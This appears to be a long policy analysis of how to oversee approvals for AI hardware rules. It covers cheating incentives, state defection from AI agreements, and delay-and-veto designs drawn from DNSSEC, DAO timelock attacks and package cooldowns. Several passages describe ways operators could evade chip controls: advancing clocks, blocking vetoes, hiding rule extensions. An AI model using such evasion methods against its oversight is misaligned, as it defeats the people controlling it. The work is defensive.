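| Chance of detection | Limit if a caught cheat keeps the gain | Limit if a caught cheat gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $90 million |
| 99% | $9.9 million | $990 million |
| 100% | $10 million | none |

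If hardware acts on an approval at once and the harm follows quickly, the middle column applies. Better monitoring then soon stops helping, because a bribe of $11 million succeeds even when detection is certain. If the hardware is still waiting when the alarm comes and somebody can block the approval, the right-hand column applies, and every improvement in monitoring raises the limit sharply. Blocking also works against a thief with nothing to lose, for whom $S$ is zero. Such a thief may still try, but with a 99% chance of detection, 99 attempts in 100 achieve nothing.

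A log of approvals lacks two guarantees that these protocols provide. Aumann and Lindell prove a minimum value for $\varepsilon$ and require the protocol itself to detect cheating, because honest participants might otherwise fail to analyse the messages. With a log, detection depends on people who may not be looking. Aumann and Lindell also require that an honest party never be accused, which a log cannot guarantee because a stolen key makes an innocent authority look guilty.

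### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to states. In their model, two major powers have agreed on AI safety rules and use the chips to verify that both comply. Either can secretly break the rules to get ahead. Once the other notices, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The question is whether the threat of losing the agreement is enough to keep both sides complying.

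They set the value of the working agreement at 1 and define three further quantities:

- $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with keeping the agreement.
- $P(\text{doom})$ is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
- $P(W\mid D)$ is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect. ($W$ here stands for winning, not for the exposure window.)

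Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A defector gets $U(W)$ only if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector wins it, so the agreement holds if

$$U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))\times P(W\mid D) < 1$$

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. They base the 10% loosely on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The product of the first two terms is $1.5 \times 0.9 = 1.35$, so the agreement holds as long as

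$$P(W\mid D) < \frac{1}{1.35} \approx 0.74$$

A state would need to be about three-quarters sure of winning before it defected. Aarne and Petrie think chips could reveal a violation quickly enough to make such confidence unlikely. If detection is very quick, both sides start the race almost level and the defector's chance of winning, $P(W\mid D)$, stays near 0.5, but the first defector can build up a lead when detection is slow.

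The result depends heavily on the value of winning.

| $U(W)$ | $P(\text{doom})$ | The agreement holds if $P(W\mid D)$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 40% | any value |

If winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, the limit falls below 0.5. Even instant detection could not sustain such an agreement, because a state would already prefer an even race to the agreement. In the last row, the race is so dangerous that a state would not defect even if it were certain to win.

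Aarne and Petrie also give a formula for that last situation, but it appears to contain a misprint. They state that the agreement is stable whatever the value of $P(W\mid D)$ if $P(\text{doom}) > 1/U(W)$. Setting $P(W\mid D)$ to 1 in their own inequality gives a different threshold:

$$P(\text{doom}) > 1-\frac{1}{U(W)}$$

For $U(W) = 1.5$, the correct threshold is 33%, but the printed formula gives 67%. The two formulas agree only at $U(W) = 2$, and above that value the printed one sets the threshold too low. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, the agreement counts as safe under the printed formula, although anyone with more than about a 36% chance of winning would gain by defecting. The misprint does not affect the 0.74 figure, which comes from the inequality.

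They also say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still want to join the agreement. At $U(W) = 1.5$, this requires $P(\text{doom})$ to be above about 17%. At 10%, the risk in their main example, the race is worth $1.35 \times 0.8 = 1.08$ to that state.

They concede that counting defeat and catastrophe equally is unrealistic, because most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. Suppose losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0. The condition becomes

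$$0.9\times\left[1.5\,P(W\mid D)+0.3\,(1-P(W\mid D))\right] < 1$$

and the limit drops from 0.74 to about 0.68. That weakens the agreement somewhat without changing the overall picture. A harder problem for approvals is that the model covers two powers with a lot to lose. It doesn't apply to a terrorist group, which neither values the agreement nor expects to win a race.

The model also bears on the choice between detection and prevention. An agreement based on verification lets states see violations but does not stop them in hardware, while a ruleset has the chips block them. Aarne and Petrie generally favour verification, although a ruleset might seem more stable. Verification leaves rivals free to respond to a violation at once. If a state secretly finds a way round a ruleset, its rivals remain bound by their own chips and need time to free themselves, which raises $P(W\mid D)$.

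They allow one exception. If a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give a state a decisive advantage, the others could not respond in time, and an agreement that relied only on verification would be dangerous. In the model, $P(W\mid D)$ would approach 1, and defection would be worth 1.35 at their central values. With nearly real-time verification, the decisive act would have to be complete within perhaps a few hours. In April 2025 they judged that this "does not, currently, appear particularly plausible".

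### Task length and the speed of harm

AI systems have become much more capable since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended these measurements in November to much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in the original measurements and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

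METR measures a task's length by how long people need to do it, not how long the model takes. A model might finish a ten-hour task in minutes or in days, so the measurement can't be used as a value of $\tau$. It does suggest that an attacker could hand longer pieces of the work to a machine. That could mean fewer accomplices and fewer chances for somebody to notice or refuse, but it would not make a virus grow faster.

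The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that many practical tasks need a success rate higher than 50%. This is somewhat reassuring if an attack has to work the first time, but much less so if the attacker can keep trying.

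Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Attackers may need that kind of judgement to choose a target or adapt a plan when something goes wrong. Defenders also need it to decide whether a specification has a dangerous gap, so the weakness could slow their AI systems too.

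A second METR study is more relevant to the race between states. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Newsroom America's summary is that the pace of progress may have doubled. If a state that broke an agreement could also double its pace, a month of undetected work would give it the lead that two months gave earlier. $P(W\mid D)$ would then rise even if detection became no slower.

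Neither study shows that anyone could take decisive action within hours, so they don't refute Aarne and Petrie's judgement of April 2025. But they make it risky to rely on that judgement without rechecking it, at least for harms done mainly through software, with few physical steps. The judgement also assumed that states would learn of a violation almost immediately. Fina's certificate went unreported for 99 days, and an attacker with that much time would not need to act within hours.

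## How a compulsory wait between logging and activation works

A compulsory wait gives monitors time to find a bad approval before any hardware can use it. The signing authority must first publish the approval, and hardware rejects it until a fixed period, the activation delay $D$, has passed. A veto during that period stops the approval before it takes effect. The internet's domain name system already uses a similar wait to protect its most important keys.

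### From signature to activation

For AI approvals, the procedure could run in this order:

1. The authority signs the approval and sends it to the log with the full text of the specification.
2. The log adds the entry to its tree. Cosigners, the outside services that check the log, publish a copy and sign the new root with the current time. The wait begins.
3. Monitors read the specification. Anyone entitled to veto it can do so, and the veto goes into the log too.
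4. After the wait, a separate status service signs a statement that no veto stands.
5. The operator passes all this to the device, which checks it and activates the approval.

The device's check is short:

```
may_activate(approval, proof, cosignatures, statement):
    refuse unless at least k authorised keys signed the approval
    refuse unless the proof shows the approval in the cosigned tree
    start = publication time according to the cosignatures
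    now   = trusted time
    refuse unless now - start >= D
    refuse unless the status service signed the statement
    refuse unless the statement covers this approval and reports no veto
    refuse unless statement.time >= start + D
    refuse unless now - statement.time <= maximum age
    accept
```

If any check fails, the device keeps working under its existing approvals. The statement must be dated after the wait ends. Otherwise, an operator could collect one on the first day, before anybody had read the entry, and present it on the last day.

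### When the clock starts

The date that the authority writes on the approval can't start the clock, because a dishonest authority can write an earlier one, as WoSign did on its certificates. The timestamp in an SCT comes from the log, but the entry may become public only after the merge delay $m$. The time left for review is then

$$R = \max(0,\; D-m)$$

With a 24-hour wait and a 24-hour MMD, a log can meet its MMD and still publish the entry only when the hardware begins to accept it. If the wait starts at publication instead, $R = D$ however long the log takes to publish.

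The table applies both rules to the incomplete pathogen list. As before, the monitor needs five hours and withdrawal takes ten, and a program places the order four hours after the hardware accepts the approval.

| Event | Clock starts at the SCT | Clock starts at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Logs return SCTs | hour 1 | hour 1 |
| Entry becomes public | hour 25 | hour 25 |
| Wait ends | hour 25 | hour 49 |
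| Program orders the pathogen | hour 29 | never |
| Monitor raises the alarm | hour 30 | hour 30 |
| Approval withdrawn | hour 40 | hour 40 |
| Exposure window | 15 hours | none |

With a one-minute MMD, the two rules differ by only a minute. Starting the wait at publication is still better, because reviewers then get the full review time even if an outage at the log delays publication.

The device didn't monitor the log, so it has to infer the publication time from the dates on the cosignatures, and some cosigners may lie. Suppose there are five cosigners and at most two are dishonest. The device should use the third-earliest date, because at least one honest cosigner must have published the entry by then. The two dishonest cosigners also can't delay the approval by withholding their signatures, since the three honest dates are enough. In general, withstanding $f$ dishonest cosigners requires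 $2f+1$ cosigners in total, and the device uses the $(f+1)$-th earliest date.

A device could also start its own timer when it first receives proof that the entry is in the tree. That would make backdating impossible, but a new device would have to wait the full period even for an approval that had been public for years.

### What has to fit inside the wait

When the clock starts at publication, the merge delay drops out of the exposure window:

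$$W = \max(0,\; n_1 + n_2 + v - D)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are still the times to notice and to judge the approval, and $v$ is the time from that judgement until the approval can no longer be used. The wait prevents all use of the approval only if

$$n_1 + n_2 + v < D$$

Monitors who miss this deadline only shorten the window. But in the pathogen example, the order would go through if they were more than four hours late.

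In the watched version of the Fina case, noticing, judging and revoking the certificate took 19 hours and 17 minutes from publication. A 24-hour wait would have prevented any use of the certificate, with less than five hours to spare. In the unwatched case, the same wait would have cut the exposure from 102 days to 101.

### A 30-day wait for new DNS keys

The domain name system (DNS) translates site names into internet addresses. Under its security extension, DNSSEC, operators sign their parts of the system, and the computers that look up names, called resolvers, check the signatures. Resolvers start from a few public keys they already trust, called trust anchors. Operators sometimes have to replace a trust anchor. A resolver that updates itself can verify the new key only through signatures made with the old ones, and a thief may hold one of the old keys.

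The standard for such replacements is RFC 5011, *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007). It describes an owner with two keys, A and B, and a thief who has stolen B. If resolvers accepted new keys at once, the thief could use B to introduce a key C and keep using C after the owner revoked B.

RFC 5011 therefore makes the resolver start a timer when it first sees C in a validly signed list of keys. The timer runs for at least 30 days, and the resolver has to fetch the list at least every 15 days. If a validly signed list arrives without C, the resolver cancels the timer. After the timer expires, the resolver trusts C only once it has fetched another validly signed list that contains C.

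Revocation has no waiting period. The owner publishes B marked as revoked and signed with B, and any resolver that sees this permanently stops trusting B. The thief can also revoke B, but not A, because that requires A's private key. If the owner revokes every key that vouched for C before the timer runs out, C never becomes trusted. So an owner who notices the theft within 30 days can undo it if one of the old keys is still safe.

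StJohns admits that this does not completely solve the problem, because a resolver can act only on the data it receives. A thief who controls one resolver's connection can hide the revocation and supply lists signed with B until the timer runs out. StJohns considers this no worse than the situation without the standard. This weakness would be much bigger in AI hardware, where the operator normally controls the device's connection and may also want the bad approval.

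An attacker can also exploit the cancellation rule without any stolen key. Hardaker and Kumari (2017), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, a draft addition to the standard, describe an attacker who replays an old list from before the new key existed. Its signature is still valid, so the resolver starts counting again later. If the owner switches to the new key after exactly 30 days, such a resolver is left without a usable key until an administrator repairs it. Hardaker and Kumari asked five DNSSEC experts how long an owner should wait before switching, and all five gave an unsafe answer. For the key at the top of the whole system, the root key, they calculated

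$$30 + 21 + 1 + 4 = 56 \text{ days}$$

The 21 days are how long an old signature stays valid, the one day is the interval between a resolver's checks, and the four days are a safety margin. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names, planned to wait 70 days. Blocking a revocation is harder because the attacker has to replay old data at every check rather than just once.

The wait works on a large scale. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the publication of the newest DNS root key to 11 January 2025 and expected resolvers to begin trusting it 30 days later, on 10 February. Verisign found that the share of resolvers trusting the key rose sharply after that date, and by July 2026 ICANN put it at more than 95% of those that report. The root began using only the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN declared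 the switch complete four days later but was still assessing reports of affected systems. Because the new key was legitimate, the switch tested the timer but not whether anyone could stop a fraudulent key.

### A clock the operator cannot advance

An operator with a bad approval has a reason to make the device's clock run fast to shorten the wait, or slow to delay the approval's expiry. The clock has to resist both, even when the device has no outside power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on rule-enforcing AI chips, puts the clock inside the tamper detection. It suggests batteries, or a circuit that destroys the device if the power fails.

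*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a simpler alternative, a counter of the processor's cycles, but warns that an operator could save up permitted time by leaving the chip idle. Idling is safe for a compulsory wait because it makes the wait longer, but running the chip 10% above its normal speed would end a ten-day wait in about nine days.

The device can mostly rely on the date in the status service's statement instead of its own clock. If that date is after the end of the wait, the wait is over, provided the service has not falsified the date. The device then only has to check that the statement is recent. It can do this by generating a random number and accepting only a statement that includes it, since the service could not have signed such a statement in advance. For an offline device, somebody would have to carry the number to the service and bring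 the statement back.

### Silence or a signed all-clear

A simpler device would activate the approval at the end of the wait unless it had received a veto. An operator could block the veto by unplugging a cable, and the device could not distinguish that case from one in which nobody opposed the approval. For this device $v$ has no upper limit, so no wait is long enough to guarantee that a veto arrives in time.

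If the device needs a signed all-clear, withholding messages does not get around a veto. The operator has to obtain the all-clear, and an honest status service will not issue one for a vetoed approval. The veto also takes effect sooner, because it only has to reach the service and not every device.

The service should be able to prove that an approval has not been vetoed. An ordinary log's hash tree can prove that an entry is present but not that one is absent, so the service could keep a second tree of vetoed approvals, sorted by their hashes. Suppose, with short numbers in place of real hashes, that 42 and 88 are neighbours in this tree. Showing that they are neighbours proves that approval 50 is not in the tree. Whoever filed a veto can check that it is there. A proof of absence has to refer to a recent root, because a root from before the veto would give a valid but outdated answer.

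| What goes wrong | Silence counts as consent | Device needs a signed all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Operator withholds a veto | approval takes effect | approval stays blocked |
| Status service breaks down | approvals take effect without any check for vetoes | new approvals have to wait |
| Status service hides a veto | device may still learn of it another way | approval takes effect |
| Nobody reads the specification | approval takes effect | approval takes effect |

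A signed all-clear is better for dangerous capabilities, but it gives the status service a lot of power. Requiring all-clears from any two of three services would reduce the danger, because two services would have to collude to hide a veto. It would also make outages less disruptive. If each service is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least two are available 99.97% of the time, whereas all three are available only 97% of the time.

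The last row of the table is harder to fix. An all-clear means that nobody with a veto used it, so an approval that nobody read gets one as easily as an approval that ten specialists examined. The device could also require signatures from named reviewers who have read the text, but those would in effect be further approvals, and the reviewers could be bribed or mistaken like any other signers. The public wait would still be useful because it gives everybody else a chance to notice what the reviewers missed.

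### Who may veto

A reasonable design is to let anyone post an objection in the log but give veto keys only to a limited number of bodies independent of the signing authority, such as foreign regulators or, for a list of pathogens, specialist laboratories. If only the authority could veto an approval, the wait would help it correct mistakes but would not restrain abuse. A competitor could easily block every approval if vetoes were open to everyone.

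Suppose ten bodies hold veto keys. Independently of the others, each has a 20% chance of recognising a bad approval and a 2% chance of wrongly vetoing a good one.

| Rule | Bad approvals stopped | Good approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One veto is enough | 89% | 18% |
| Two vetoes are necessary | 62% | 1.6% |

The 89% figure is probably too high, since specialists with similar training tend to miss the same things, but the table still shows the drawback of each rule. Blocking almost a fifth of good approvals would soon create pressure to abolish the veto, while requiring two vetoes lets through many more bad approvals.

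A temporary veto avoids part of this dilemma. One body could pause an approval once, for a fixed extra period, and the pause would lapse unless a second body confirmed it. A single body could then delay a good approval but not block it. If the reasons for a pause were published, the other nine bodies would also know where to look, so they should catch more than they would by reading alone. Each veto should be signed by the body that issued it, so that others can see if a body makes a habit of frivolous vetoes. It should also include a date and the hash of the approval, so that nobody can replay an old veto as attackers can replay old DNS key lists.

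A stolen veto key is usually less dangerous than a stolen signing key, because a thief can only use it to block approvals. The exception is when an approval would repair a faulty specification, because vetoing it leaves the faulty version in force.

### Rule updates in the designs for AI chips

The 2025 designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees already contain many of these parts. In *Technical Options*, a second processor guards each AI chip. It hashes each rule update and accepts it if at least $k$ of the $n$ authorised signers have validly signed it. Large changes could require more signatures than small ones.

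Operators might avoid a stricter rule by not installing it. *Technical Options* therefore suggests requiring each chip to have a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest version of the rules the chip may run. A licence can reach a disconnected chip through any channel, including a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. With three-month licences, an operator could delay a new rule for up to three months.

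For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement in which all of a small group of approvers, probably major powers, must sign every update, so any of them can block it. They also discuss $k$-of-$n$ voting, and say a state needs at least $n-k$ votes to block an update alone. The correct minimum is $n-k+1$. If four of five votes are enough, a state with one vote can't stop the other four.

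In the basic arrangement, each update expires after perhaps three months, measured by an onboard clock, and the chip locks if no new update has replaced the old one. One approver could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie let a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules.

This exception creates a new way to cheat. All the approvers might sign a stricter update, after which one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that newer rules exist. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies and find a limitation in each:

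- Extensions could need more signatures, but then a few approvers could hold the others to ransom by refusing to sign.
- Chips could prove remotely which version they run, but a state could claim that missing chips were lost in transit.
- Each approver's key could sit in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but the details need further research.

The update process in *Technical Options*, Aarne and Petrie's arrangement, and the 2024 memo all lack both a public log of updates and a compulsory wait. An approver vetoes an update by not signing it. Once enough approvers have signed, an operator can install the update immediately, before anyone outside the group has a chance to object.

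*Technical Options* proposes a long wait for data. A developer could get around a limit on the size of a training run by feeding the results of one run into the next as if they were outside data. To prevent this, chips could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor or a public blockchain shows that its hash existed months earlier. The same kind of evidence could show how old a rule is.

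To include a log and a wait, designers would have to add the other conditions in the pseudocode above to the signature check. The licence could double as the all-clear, since it is already a recent signed message that the chip needs to keep running. Extensions would also have to go through the log. The other approvers would then see a secret extension before it took effect, and licences that required the newest version would make that extension useless.

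The wait also has to fit the expiry dates. If rules last 90 days and the wait is 30, the approvers must log the next version by day 60 or the chips will lock. They would need to log an extension of the current rules at the same time, in case somebody vetoes the new ones near the end of the wait.

Under the design in *Technical Options*, an update can change how the chip accepts later updates, so a single approval could abolish the wait or replace the veto keys. Such a change could defeat the whole arrangement, so it must go through the log and the full wait under the old rules, with the old veto keys still in force.

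A log would help with another problem that *Technical Options* raises, which is that an approver can easily prove that it signed an update, but would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key to prove that it didn't. If chips reject unlogged updates, an approver may still have signed one in secret, but no chip will accept it.

The hardest feature to add, for political reasons, may be a way for outsiders to stop an update. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on being able to block updates themselves, but those states may not want to give outsiders the same power. They might more readily accept a temporary pause, because they could still go ahead after hearing the objection in public.

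## What delays have achieved in blockchains and software packages

Nobody has yet built AI hardware with a compulsory wait, but two other fields have tried delaying public changes. On blockchains, a change to a financial service's rules often waits for days while anyone can read it. In open-source software, many installers can now ignore a new release until it is several days old. Attackers have tested both kinds of delay, so there is some evidence of what people catch when they have time to look.

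### Timelocks on a contract's rules

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Many services let a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) change their contracts. Its members vote with tokens, which anyone can usually buy. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes the usual procedure. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal with the code to carry it out. Voting opens after a delay and lasts several days. If the proposal passes, many DAOs send it to a timelock, a contract that waits a set time before carrying out a change.

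The lending service Compound has a design that many others copied. A contract called the governor counts the votes and places a successful proposal in the timelock, with the earliest time it may run. Feichtinger and colleagues report that almost two days pass before voting opens and that the timelock adds two more after the vote. Any change to shorten the timelock's delay must also go through the timelock. In the version audited by the security company OpenZeppelin (2020), a "guardian" account could also cancel any proposal that had not yet run. Compound no longer had a guardian by March 2024, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

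This closely resembles the procedure for AI approvals, with the timelock in place of the hardware. The big difference is that the blockchain serves as the log, the clock and the device at once. A cancellation recorded on the blockchain therefore always reaches the timelock, whereas the operator of an AI chip can stop a cancellation from reaching the chip by unplugging the cable.

### Two attacks that anyone could have read

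Beanstalk issued a digital coin meant to be worth one US dollar. Its ordinary proposals took effect only after voting closed, but an emergency route let a proposal run one day after submission if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis* describes how an attacker used this route in April 2022. The attacker submitted two proposals, one to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and one to give $250,000 to Ukraine, then waited a day.

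On 17 April the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker used the money to get a two-thirds majority, ran the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Two days later, Beanstalk was offering the attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

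The Beanstalk proposal had been public for a day. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that it was disguised as a donation to Ukraine. The developers said they had found it "very strange" but hadn't realised an attack was under way. The time to notice, $n_1$ in the terms used for certificates, was short enough, but the time to judge, $n_2$, was longer than the wait.

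Beanstalk's delay also came at the wrong point, between the proposal's submission and the vote, with none between the vote and the theft. For a day, people could see a suspicious proposal that appeared to have little support, but the votes for it and the theft then happened at the same moment. An AI log would have the same fault if it published a draft specification early but the signatures only at activation. Reviewers should get the full delay after enough key-holders have signed.

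The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital money came from, exploited a different weakness. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked almost the same as one the members had already accepted. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the attacker had deliberately added one function, which let the proposal's code destroy itself. The members approved the proposal. On 20 May the attacker triggered the function, replaced the old contract with malicious code and used it to withdraw the organisation's tokens.

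Anyone could read the self-destruct function in the proposal's code, but it would have looked harmless to someone who checked only what the proposal did at the time. The vote approved whatever code the proposal's contract contained, and the attacker changed that code after the vote. A longer delay would have helped only if somebody had asked what the self-destruct function was for.

An AI specification could hide the same trick by referring to something outside itself, such as "the current list of pathogens" on a website. Reviewers would approve a sound list, and somebody could shorten it after the delay. The log entry should therefore include a hash of every file the specification depends on, and the hardware should reject any file that doesn't match its hash. Comparing the new text with an earlier approval also helps, but only if reviewers concentrate on the differences and are not reassured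 by the similarity.

### Changes that people stopped in time

In July 2024, Compound's two-day wait gave its members time to stop a transfer of about $24 million. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large token holder known as Humpy, wanted to move 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens into an investment scheme the group controlled. Their proposal, number 289, was dated 24 July (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024) and passed on 28 July with nearly 52% of the vote (The Defiant). A small group had bought enough tokens to win narrowly, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). By some estimates, the transfer would have given Humpy enough tokens to influence later votes (Unchained, *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*).

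The two sides negotiated while the transfer was in the timelock. Humpy cancelled the transfer, and in return Compound agreed to distribute 30% of its reserves to people who lock up their COMP tokens.

The members had to bargain because none of them could veto the transfer. They had submitted a defensive proposal, 290, which according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* would have given a community group control of the timelock and the power to cancel changes. But Rekt dates it to 28 July, the day proposal 289 passed. Proposal 290 would normally have waited almost two days for voting to open, then spent several more in the vote and another two in the timelock, so it would probably have taken effect too late to stop the transfer.

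ENS, which runs a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, described the same weakness in its rules, which required a cancellation to go through the same process as a malicious proposal. As a stopgap, its members gave the votes of 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals. A veto of an AI approval would also be useless if it needed the same signatures and wait as the approval.

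Yam Finance, a DAO that held over $3 million, narrowly escaped an attack that began on 7 July 2022. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the attacker submitted a malicious proposal in a way that made it hard to see, and that it went undetected for two days. The team still had time to stop it, but with a delay of only one day, as under Beanstalk's emergency rule, the proposal could have taken effect before anyone noticed it.

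Indexed Finance was an abandoned project that still held some money. In November 2023, an attacker bought enough of its tokens to propose taking all the money. One of the founders called for help, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. They then proposed to put the money permanently out of everyone's reach. A second attacker arrived with enough tokens to outvote them, but their proposal was a day ahead and would have locked the money away before the attacker could take it. The attacker settled for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues, who describe the case, attribute the escape to luck and unorthodox proposals.

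A delay achieves nothing if nobody reads the proposals during it. At Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would react during the seven-day votes, and nobody did. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition in October 2023. In Becker's terms, the attacker had measured $p$, the probability of being caught, before risking anything. Somebody planning to abuse a signing key could do the same with odd but harmless approvals, so reviewers should publicly question those too.

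Synthetify is an extreme case, but low attention is common. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, holders used an average of 5% of all tokens in recent votes, even though their own money was often at stake.

The trading service Drift lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Halborn writes that Drift's security council had abolished its timelocks, the mandatory waits before approved changes take effect, a few days earlier and needed only two of five signatures. According to TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attackers had tricked council members into signing hidden authorisations in advance. The attackers made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. A timelock would have given the council time to detect and reverse the changes that made these withdrawals possible. Any change to a timelock must therefore itself go through the full wait.

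Blockaid, a security company, counted at least seven hostile takeovers of such voting systems between 9 June and 6 August 2026, and names the lack of a timelock as one reason these takeovers work. The cases in this section support the conclusion that people can stop a bad change within two days if somebody notices it and can block it. They are not a controlled comparison, though. Services without a timelock may also be careless in other ways, and a quietly cancelled change is less likely to make the news than a theft.

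### A week to challenge a result

In optimistic rollups, the delay gives people time to check transaction results rather than rule changes. A rollup processes transactions more cheaply outside the main blockchain, then reports the results to it. An optimistic rollup reports them without proof that they are correct, but anyone can recompute them and dispute a false one during a challenge period, commonly about seven days. Users usually have to wait until the period ends to move money back to the main blockchain.

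In a common design, the two sides of a dispute repeatedly halve the computation to find the first step on which they disagree. A computation of a billion steps needs about 30 rounds. The main blockchain then carries out that step and rejects the result of whoever was wrong. One honest checker is enough, even if all the others are lazy or dishonest. A computer can find the error quickly, and much of the week-long delay is there in case an attacker tries to keep the challenge off the blockchain.

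Part of this applies to AI approvals. A single competent reader could be enough to stop a bad approval, and the delay should be long enough to allow for attempts to block the objection. But a computer can find a faulty step by recomputing it, whereas people have to settle a dispute over whether a list of pathogens is complete, and they may need longer than a week.

A rollup's operator may also be able to change its rules, which would make the challenge period worthless. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) argues that rule changes should take longer to take effect than withdrawals that users can force. It gives the example of the trading service dYdX, where changes waited at least 48 hours. If forced withdrawals take less time than that, users who discover malicious code in a planned change can take their money out first. The paper also shows that this kind of delay,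 called a timelock, is not enough on its own, and that the operator must follow a secure upgrade process, whoever decides on the upgrade.

Leaving is convenient because users don't have to persuade anyone that the change is bad. There is no real equivalent for dangerous AI approvals. A data centre could refuse to install a specification it distrusts, but that would not protect its staff from a virus made with someone else's machine. The people at risk need someone with the power to stop the approval for everybody.

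### Cooldowns for software packages

Most software includes packages written by other people, which programmers download from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A new release is normally available worldwide within seconds. If someone steals a package author's password and publishes a malicious version, automatic tools may therefore install it in thousands of projects before anyone has looked at it.

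A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age. Suppose the cooldown is seven days and a thief publishes a malicious version 2.4.1 on Monday. The installer keeps choosing version 2.4.0. If somebody discovers the malware on Wednesday and the registry removes it, users with the cooldown never receive it.

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he compared how long ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 could do damage before they were stopped. Eight were stopped in less than a week, and a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one of the ten. Woodruff concluded that waiting a week or two would cut exposure by 80% to 90%.

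Woodruff called these ten attacks a "very small sample". Even if they had been chosen at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sample also includes only attacks that somebody found, so it leaves out any malicious release that is still doing damage undetected.

The essay *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the figures come from a time when attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If most people waited, attackers would probably adapt. The essay also cites the backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool, which was found after five weeks because a system was running more slowly than expected.

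Cooldowns nevertheless spread quickly. In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) counts five JavaScript installers that added them within six months and knows of no precedent among competing tools. The table shows some of the tools on Nesbitt's list.

| Tool | Use | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | proposes updates to projects on GitHub | optional from July 2025, later three days by default |
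| pnpm, Yarn and Bun | install JavaScript packages | optional from September or October 2025 |
| npm | installs JavaScript packages | optional from February 2026 |
| pip | installs Python packages | cut-off date from January 2026, a period in days in the next version |
| Bundler | installs Ruby packages | optional from June 2026 |
| VS Code | updates its own extensions automatically | two hours by default |
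| Snyk | proposes updates | 21 days, which users cannot change |
| gem.coop | distributes Ruby packages | 48 hours, applied by the server if users choose it |

Few projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By 30 April 2026, ten months after the feature appeared, 135 of them (about 9%) had adopted it. Seven days was by far the most common setting. Where the reason for adopting it was known, it was nearly always security, and many projects acted only because an automatic checker had warned them. None of the 135 abandoned the cooldown completely. This suggests that people tolerate a delay but seldom set one up themselves, which favours building the wait for AI approvals into the hardware.

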